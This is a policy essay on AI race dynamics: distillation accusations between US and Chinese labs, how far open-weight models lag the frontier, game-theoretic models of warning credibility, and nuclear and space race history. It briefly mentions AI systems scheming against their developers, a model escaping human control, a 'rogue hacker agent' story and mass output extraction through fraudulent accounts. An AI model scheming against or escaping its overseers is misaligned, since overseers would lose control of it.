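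Distillation also can't copy answers that the original model never gives. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government testing institutes, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary tests of cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. This would make sense if safeguards on American models had blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, because Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. But Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation at all.

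### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack using 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

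The American security agencies' advisory of 8 September named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and accused them of extracting billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

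China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a neutral method and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complained that the advisory contained no evidence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot had earlier attributed K3's improvements to changes in the model's architecture.

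People disagree less about the practice of distillation than their language suggests. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with encouragement from Beijing. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times' version of the report, notes that distillation isn't illegal. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

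It is unclear how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". In the essay's account, distillation does mainly help a follower catch up, but a follower that has caught up is better placed to overtake the leader with an innovation of its own. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that distilled abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

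All these accusations concern models that people outside the company could use. Nobody can distill a model from its announcement alone.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of how quickly followers catch up compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* ones, which people can use only through the developer. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates are a rough guide to China's position, though Alibaba and others keep some of their best models closed. The table gives recent estimates from Epoch AI and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

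| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026: best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026: DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best model in the world, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag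 rose to six months.

The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also left out models without enough public test results, and leading American companies don't always release their best models.

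In its own tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

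AISI sums up its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not itself at the frontier, so its lag on that test must be more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

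The lag may have grown again since then. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, although it used a different index from AISI's tests. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How reasoning models spread after o1

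OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering. It published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think, but it withheld the details of the training and showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Rivals therefore learned that the capability was possible and roughly how it was achieved, and they could collect the model's answers for distillation, but they learned little about the cost.

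DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. It published the model's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. Epoch AI's essay estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

R1 had not fully caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts it 12.1 points behind on a combined score from several benchmarks, where 100 is the best result of the period. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that open-weight models needed only about five to six months to match the first strong agentic models, which can carry out long tasks such as writing software.

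Rivals were already heading in the same direction as OpenAI before it announced o1. OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to think, according to Cloutier and colleagues. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek described the learning algorithm it later used for R1. Not all the public clues were useful, though. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it had tried rewarding individual steps and had not got it to work well.

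The essay also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumor is true, Anthropic must have already done most of the work before the announcement.

### Whether announcements cause the copying

A short lag before rivals match a capability could mean that the announcement helped them a great deal, that they were already working toward the same capability and the leader got there first, or that they learned from the released product rather than the news about it. OpenAI announced and released o1-preview on the same day, so we can't use its history to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the product.

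GPT-5.5 is a clear example of a short lag that an announcement can't explain. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI found that both models were among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in 16 days. Even if it had started when news of Mythos leaked in March, it would have had only four weeks.

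To isolate the effect of an announcement, researchers would need to compare capabilities that the leader kept secret, announced but did not release, and released. If followers matched the announced ones sooner than the secret ones, the announcement probably helped. Any further speed-up for the released ones would show how much access to the product helped.

The researchers would have to measure followers' lag from when the leader first had the capability, which is often well before the release. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so measuring from the release would miss those seven months. The researchers would also need to account for why companies hold models back. If companies mostly withhold their most advanced work, followers might take longer to match it simply because it is harder.

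One case from biology comes close to the middle group. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did very well in a scientific contest in late 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. A small academic team published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, the same day. The team had known AlphaFold 2's general design, but not its exact architecture or training method. According to Epoch AI's essay, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half as much computing power.

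A small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's system in about seven months without the full method. Rivals now take about as long to match some released AI models, which suggests that they don't always need access to a model to copy its capabilities. But this is only one case, the team had an outline of the method, and nobody knows how close they would have come if DeepMind had announced nothing.

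Mythos Preview might have been a better test, because Anthropic announced it and kept it from the public. But the test lasted only nine weeks, because in June Anthropic began selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5. If a Chinese company matches Mythos now, it may have learned from the announcement, from either of those products, or from neither.

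If Chinese models improve more slowly once American companies block distillation, that would suggest the American models' outputs had been helping. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and was behind schedule, Lin reports. But the US also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that month, which could slow development too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing access.

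Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested to VOA a way to tell the two effects apart. He expects losing access to the outputs of American models to slow the smaller updates between major releases first, because developers use those outputs mostly in the later stages of training. A chip shortage should mainly delay the large training runs behind new flagship models. If the smaller updates keep coming on time, distillation is probably less important than the American agencies think.

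### What a bare confidential notice would add

Suppose Washington told Beijing only that an American model could break into hospital networks without human help. Chinese engineers would have no model outputs to learn from and no new clue to the training method. Their search for that method would still take six months on average, as in the earlier example.

An announcement would make them more confident, which matters less if they were already confident. Engineers who initially thought there was a 50% chance that one of their five methods worked might have given up after three failures. If they had started at 90%, they would still be 78% sure after three failures and would probably have kept going anyway. Chinese laboratories are likely to be closer to 90% for cyber skills, which have been improving with almost every new model. An announcement would help them more if it concerned something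 few people thought possible, such as a cheap way to automate most AI research.

The notice also has to reach the engineers. Laboratories might move people from other projects to the one now known to work if Beijing passed the notice on, but their work wouldn't change if it stayed among a few senior officials. Chinese intelligence services could also use the notice, since they would know which capability to look for and might be able to guess which company had it. If they stole the method, the search in the example would fall from six months to two.

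Washington can limit this risk by leaving the method out of the announcement and keeping the laboratory secure. It has less control once the company sells access to the model, because customers can then collect its answers. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept most of Mythos's attack skills out of those answers, but Chinese developers could still copy many other abilities.

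## Why a rival may disbelieve the warning, or the next one

If Washington leaves the method out of a warning, Chinese engineers have little to copy, but the warning is also harder for Chinese officials to verify. They would have to trust a competitor that gains if China slows down.

American AI companies already face this suspicion at home. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public while warning that AI was dangerous. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. In September, a New York Assembly member complained to Axios that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite (*Labs are begging for someone to slow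 the AI race*, 2026). A warning from Washington would probably rest on these companies' tests, so Beijing would have to trust both the companies and the government.

### What a free message can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver but wants the receiver to do something slightly different from what the receiver would choose. In the model, the sender can credibly give only rough grades, such as "low" or "high", but can use more grades when the two sides' goals are closer.

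Suppose Washington knows how dangerous a new kind of model is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Beijing thinks every level is equally likely and wants to delay its program by one month for each point. Washington wants Beijing to delay one month longer. If Beijing believed the number Washington reported, Washington would overstate it by a point. Beijing would expect this and subtract one, so Washington would add more, and soon Beijing could learn nothing from the number.

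Washington would still tell the truth if it could report only two rough grades, "below 3" and "above 3". Beijing would delay by the average for the reported grade, which is 1.5 months or 6.5 months. If the true level is 2, Washington wants a delay of three months, so it reports "below 3" because 1.5 is closer to three than 6.5 is. If the level is 4, it wants five months and reports "above 3" because 6.5 is closer. The same reasoning gives the finest grades that Washington could use honestly if it wanted a longer or shorter extra delay.

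| Extra delay that Washington wants | Finest grades it can use honestly |
|---|---|
| None | Any number from 0 to 10 |
| A quarter of a month | 0–1, 1–3, 3–6 and 6–10 |
| One month | 0–3 and 3–10 |
| Two and a half months or more | None |

The grades are widest at the top, so Beijing learns least about the exact level of danger when it is highest. The table also suggests that a warning about a model escaping human control is easier to believe than one about cyberattacks. Neither state wants its models to escape, so Washington has less reason to exaggerate. But Washington might welcome a long Chinese delay in building cyberweapons even if they posed no danger to China.

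In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon studies the same problem in crises between states. He considers why German leaders in 1914 didn't simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. One difficulty is that a state has reason to say it will fight even if it won't. If saying so made an opponent demand less, every state would say it, and the opponent would learn nothing. States also sometimes hide their strength, because revealing it could make them vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. An opponent therefore can't assume that every claim is exaggerated by the same amount.

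### Signals that cost the sender something

A *costly signal* is an action that a sender would be less willing to take if its message were false. Examples in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) include mobilizing troops, building weapons and signing alliances. Fearon distinguishes between *sinking costs*, which means paying in advance, and *tying hands*, which means arranging to suffer politically at home for not following through. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he notes that real leaders don't always fit this pattern.

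Washington could make its warning more credible by first ordering American hospitals to disconnect their oldest equipment, at a cost it can't recover. Suppose this costs $5 billion and prevents $4 billion of damage if the danger is real, but none if it isn't. A Chinese slowdown would be worth $3 billion to Washington either way. An honest government comes out $2 billion ahead, and a lying one loses $2 billion, so Beijing can believe a government that gives the order. But if the slowdown were worth $6 billion, a lying government would also come out ahead, by $1 billion, and Beijing couldn't tell from the order whether the warning was true. The more a state gains from its rival's delay, the more expensive its signal has to be, which is one reason to consider pausing its own development.

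A small sacrifice doesn't convince anyone who suspects that the person giving the warning has much to gain from it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses critics who said that Elon Musk warned about AI in order to win the race or sell more products. The survey replies that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made this accusation. The donation is some evidence of sincerity, but a billionaire could easily spend as much on publicity.

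Washington could tie its hands by publicly promising to release its test results within a year. If the results were weaker than the warning implied, officials would have to explain themselves to Congress, and Beijing would remember that when it heard the next warning.

### How false alarms weaken the next warning

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular danger is real, and knows that Washington warns it of 90% of real dangers. The more often Washington also warns of dangers that aren't real, the less a warning should raise Beijing's belief.

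| Share of unreal dangers that Washington warns about | Likelihood ratio | Beijing's belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 39% |

An unreliable warning may still be enough to make Beijing prepare. If patching hospitals costs 35% as much as the harm it would prevent, patching is worthwhile once Beijing is more than 35% sure the warning is true, and either warning would make it that sure. If slowing its AI program costs 60% as much as the harm it would prevent, Beijing needs to be more than 60% sure, and only the more careful sender's warning would achieve that. After a warning from the less careful sender, Beijing could reasonably patch its hospitals and keep racing.

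In practice Beijing wouldn't know how careful Washington was. Suppose Beijing at first thinks Washington is equally likely to be careful, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, or alarmist, with a rate of 60%. An alarmist Washington is three times as likely to raise a false alarm, so each false alarm Beijing sees divides the odds that Washington is careful by three.

| False alarms seen so far | Chance that Washington is careful | Beijing's belief after the next warning |
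|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 41% |
| 3 | 4% | 40% |

The first false alarm hurts Washington's credibility the most. After that, Beijing already thinks Washington is probably alarmist and learns little from another mistake. Beijing's belief in the danger after a warning never falls below 39% here, but only because Beijing has ruled out a false-alarm rate above 60%. If it suspected that Washington sent warnings just to slow it down, regardless of the danger, a warning might leave its belief at 30%.

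A true warning wouldn't repair the damage, because both kinds of sender warn about real dangers equally often. Washington would have to stay quiet about something that turned out to be harmless, which a careful sender is twice as likely to do. One such silence after a single false alarm would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is careful from 25% to 40%. But Beijing would know about the silence only if Washington told it about tests that had found no danger.

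A successful warning can look like a false alarm, and the sender can lose some credibility even though it was right. Suppose the danger is real, but Chinese hospitals patch their software in time and no attack succeeds. If Beijing concludes that there was never any danger, its belief in the next warning falls from 49% to 44%. Even if Beijing knows that patching would have stopped any attack, its belief should fall to 46%, because alarmist senders warn more often, which makes any warning some evidence that the sender is alarmist.

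### GPT-2 and Mythos

OpenAI raised a well-known alarm of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and declined to release the full version. It released the smallest version at once and the larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, explains that this *staged release* left time to study the risks and benefits between versions.

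Many people in the industry thought OpenAI was overreacting. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the magazine that AI developers would one day need precedents for handling risky research and had to start creating them. Before OpenAI released the full model, several other researchers reproduced it in whole or in part, and one of them, Conor Leahy, said he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

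When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. That doesn't prove the warning was a false alarm, because the public hadn't had the full model during those nine months and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see every threat. The record doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm or there was none to prevent.

Seven years after GPT-2, critics cited it to cast doubt on a different company's warning. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a model too dangerous to release, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. After Anthropic put the model on sale with safeguards, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that the company had played the media "like a fiddle" and compared the episode to 2019.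 But a company that had found a real danger and dealt with it would also be expected to release the model with safeguards, so outsiders can't easily tell a sincere warning from hype.

People still believed evidence after GPT-2, though. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that this time Anthropic had evidence to show, in the form of thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. The cybersecurity experts in Scientific American agreed that the model's abilities mattered, though some rejected the most alarming claims. Newport was more skeptical in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointing out that Anthropic had already credited the older Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but Newport thought it was hard to say how much better Mythos was while Anthropic kept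 it private.

### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, and it is mixed. On average, 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). People in tornado-prone areas still take shelter, so a few false alarms do not generally make people stop listening.

For that study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a resident's county didn't predict whether they took protective action, and the researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions of how often they got false alarms were unrelated to the real rate in their county. Oddly, the people who thought false alarms were most common were more likely to take shelter.

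Tornado casualty figures suggest that false alarms do some harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different false-alarm rates and found "strong" statistical evidence that a higher recent rate in an area raises deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The newspaper also quotes James Spann, an Alabama forecaster who was sure that false alarms had killed people in 2011. His example is weak evidence, because almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham had been false, which is barely above the national average.

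These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people who tell a survey that they would take shelter may not do so when a warning comes. Casualties are a better measure of what people did, though places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. False alarms probably weaken later warnings, but by less than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

The effect could be stronger between rival states. A weather forecaster gains nothing when a family shelters in the basement, so the family can attribute a false alarm to honest error. If a warning from Washington proved false, Beijing would have to wonder whether Washington had lied. Explaining what went wrong might help. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises that agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism by being open.

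People also ignore warnings they believe. Residents told to evacuate have worried about travel costs, dangerous roads and looters, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). A government that expects to lose a race by slowing down has a stronger reason than those residents to ignore a warning it believes.

### Why the closest rival is the one most likely to believe

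*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses both problems. It models two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper's main claim is that a race makes warnings look manipulative, so even good evidence may not lead to action if the rival suspects exaggeration.

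One result is a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its current state even after conditions have changed enough that one would expect it to move. In the paper, the laboratories act only on very high risks because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose each would start the safety project at a 20% risk of disaster if it had no competitor, but waits for 50% because it has one. If both then see convincing evidence of a 40% risk, neither starts the project. Washington could send Beijing an honest warning, and Beijing could believe it, without either slowing down.

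Even a real accident might not slow a rival down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. A limited AI disaster raises the players' estimates of the danger, but they are still under pressure to deploy first, and in some cases they hurry more. The disaster slows them down only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. A message about a laboratory test would probably have even less effect in such a race than a limited disaster.

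The conference paper also finds that a laboratory can destroy trust by disclosing only its most alarming evidence. Suppose Washington reports that its model broke into three hospital networks. A strong model breaks into any given network 90% of the time and a weak one 15% of the time, and Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is strong. If Beijing believes that Washington tried only three networks, the report raises that estimate to 99%. But if Beijing suspects that Washington tried 20 and reported only three successes, the estimate rises to just 42%, because a weak model would also break into at least three out of 20 more often than not. Beijing might suspect this even if Washington had tried only three, so Washington would need to convince Beijing that it had reported every attempt.

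According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the receiver will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. A Chinese laboratory that expects to have a similar model in two months can then find out whether Washington lied, so Washington has less to gain by lying. The laboratory may also have seen early signs of the same ability in its own models.

But a rival that close is also the most dangerous one to warn, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model hostile states give up the most safety when they know the gap is small. A distant follower would have the least reason to cut corners after learning the gap, but it is also the least able to tell whether the warning is true. If its engineers ran the hospital test on their own weaker model, the model would fail to get in, and they might conclude that Washington had made up the warning.

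A warning would be easier to check if rivals agreed on tests in advance, but even American companies haven't agreed on any among themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. It proposes common thresholds based on expected harm for cyber and biological risks, and on the observed pace of AI progress for automated AI research. The conference paper offers a simple way to score warnings, based on a published *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

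A rival may also believe only part of a warning. According to a news aggregator's summary, Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* raises the concern that investors will take OpenAI's statements that AI is dangerous to mean that it is powerful. Chinese generals could react similarly. They might accept that an American model can break into hospitals, since that fits what they already fear, but dismiss the claim that the model is hard to control as an attempt to slow them down. The warning would then make winning the race seem more valuable without making the race seem more dangerous.

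## What rivals did when they learned of a lead in the nuclear and space races

In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that a bomb using about 25 pounds of enriched uranium could be ready in two to three years. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the secret police, suspected a trap, and German armies were advancing on Moscow. Nobody acted on the report, as the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

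Over the next twenty years, the Soviet Union and the United States repeatedly learned, or thought they had, that a rival was ahead, and they often sped up afterward. To judge whether the news caused them to speed up, we need to know what they already knew and what else was happening at the time.

### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from the absence of fission papers in 1942 that the West was secretly working on nuclear weapons, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised his research, and then wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

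Soviet scientists had already learned a lot from Western publications. Maslov urged military work on uranium in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), citing mostly foreign research. That same year, two other physicists relied on a paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had published the paper in Britain after wondering whether he should.

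Stalin restarted uranium research on 28 September 1942. The Soviet State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Holloway links the decision to intelligence about German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin by a different route from the British report.

Western secrecy gave Flerov a clue, but Soviet spies had sent much better information a year earlier. Neither led to a large project. When Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for more staff in May 1945, they wanted only 400 people.

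### Truman's remark at Potsdam

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first American atomic test, President Harry Truman mentioned to Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. No official record of the conversation has been found, according to the State Department's *Editor's Note*, and those present remembered Stalin's reply differently. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that Truman didn't call the weapon atomic.

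Truman thought Stalin had not understood him, and said so in a note on the back of a photograph of the conference, which the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* reproduces. But Soviet agents had already reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, and Stalin probably saw this report just before he left for Potsdam.

Truman's remark may still have sped up the Soviet project. In an excerpt from his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin concludes that it appears to have done so. He cites Marshal Georgy Zhukov's recollection that Stalin told Molotov the same evening that they needed to talk to Kurchatov about speeding up.

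Hiroshima explains the size of the acceleration better than Truman's remark does. Stalin ordered a crash program on 20 August, 27 days after the remark and two weeks after the bombing. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put a nine-man committee under Beria in charge of all atomic work and told him to gather more foreign intelligence about atomic bombs. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, many of them mining uranium. Holloway thinks the bomb's success shocked Stalin, even though he knew about the American project, because the weapon was more destructive than the Soviets had expected.

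Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam could have brought the Soviet crash program forward by about two weeks at most, because Stalin would have learned about Hiroshima 13 days later anyway. The Soviets then took four years to build a bomb.

The way Truman told Stalin about the new weapon may have done more damage than the disclosure itself. Zhukov took the remark as an attempt at political blackmail. Truman's advisers had recommended telling the Soviets that the United States was working on an atomic bomb and expected to use it against Japan. The physicist Niels Bohr had gone further, hoping that the great powers would see the bomb as a common threat and cooperate.

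Holloway used to agree with Bohr, but he now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still believes Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb and proposed talks on how to handle it after the war. He thinks this might have reduced mistrust, but admits Stalin might have taken even that as a threat.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project. Gordin said in a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010) that the censors allowed only facts that a well-equipped laboratory could have worked out within one to two years. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it widely. They learned from it and other public sources how many plants they needed and the order of the main processes.

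The most important thing the Soviets learned from spies was that plutonium wouldn't work in the simplest kind of bomb, in which a tube fires one piece of metal into another. It had to be *imploded*, or crushed inward from all sides. Gordin says the spies passed on only the basic idea, while Holloway says the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviets certainly meant to copy it. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) ordered work on counterparts to both American designs. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway they copied the plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

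An early printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The censors cut the sentence from a later edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it in the Russian translation. The translators had evidently compared the editions, so the deletion may have drawn their attention to the sentence.

Information couldn't supply the Soviets with uranium, which they had barely looked for before August 1945. They got most of their early supply from Eastern Europe. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems producing plutonium helped delay it until August 1949. Gordin thinks the Soviets would not have needed much longer even without spies. The Smyth Report probably saved them some wrong turns, but it is unlikely to have persuaded Stalin to build a bomb, since it came out less than a week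 after Hiroshima had shown him what one could do.

The American lead also made it easier for Soviet scientists to justify their work. According to Gordin, they felt that the Americans had already settled the moral question of whether to build an atomic bomb, and that a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own.

### From the first Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and kept quiet about it. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, suggests that Soviet leaders feared an American attack before they had built up a stockpile. According to Burr, the Americans were filtering radioactive dust from the air over the North Pacific, and on 9 September, 11 days after the test, Truman received a report that the dust most likely came from an atomic explosion in Asia.

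Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, to general surprise. A year earlier, the CIA had said that the Soviets would probably test their first bomb in mid-1953. Molotov had hinted in 1947 that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, but American forecasters had little reason to trust such claims, and the Soviets did not have a bomb then.

In late January 1950 Truman announced an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than an atomic one. Scientists had been debating the idea since 1942, and most of those involved opposed it. Gordin argues that the Soviet test gave supporters such as the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, a powerful new argument. The test probably tipped the decision, though it might have had much less effect if the bomb had not already had supporters.

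Truman's announcement then prompted a Soviet decision, and the evidence of cause and effect is stronger here than in any of the other cases. Soviet spies had passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and two Soviet groups had been studying designs since 1948. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going ahead. Beria did not act because he was busy with the first atomic test, and he waited for months after it succeeded. When he learned of Truman's announcement, he immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them around 24 February. In his covering letter Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy would have it.

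Truman had announced only a plan to build a hydrogen bomb, since nobody yet had a working design. Gordin thinks the Soviets would almost certainly have built one even if the Americans had not. Truman's announcement therefore probably affected when the Soviets started, but not whether they did.

Later tests suggest that a demonstration has less effect if the rival can't tell what happened. In November 1952 the United States set off a hydrogen device with the force of ten million tons of TNT. According to Holloway, the Soviets paid it limited attention because they weren't sure it was a hydrogen device and didn't know how powerful it was. By the spring of 1954 they had aircraft collecting fallout and could tell that a new series of American tests was thermonuclear. Those tests, Holloway writes, seem to have spurred Soviet physicists to find the design they tested in November 1955. But the physicists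 had also done more than a year of extra research by then, so better detection may not fully explain the difference.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Each side already knew that the other had a satellite program, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that after Sputnik, Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. An American launch failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

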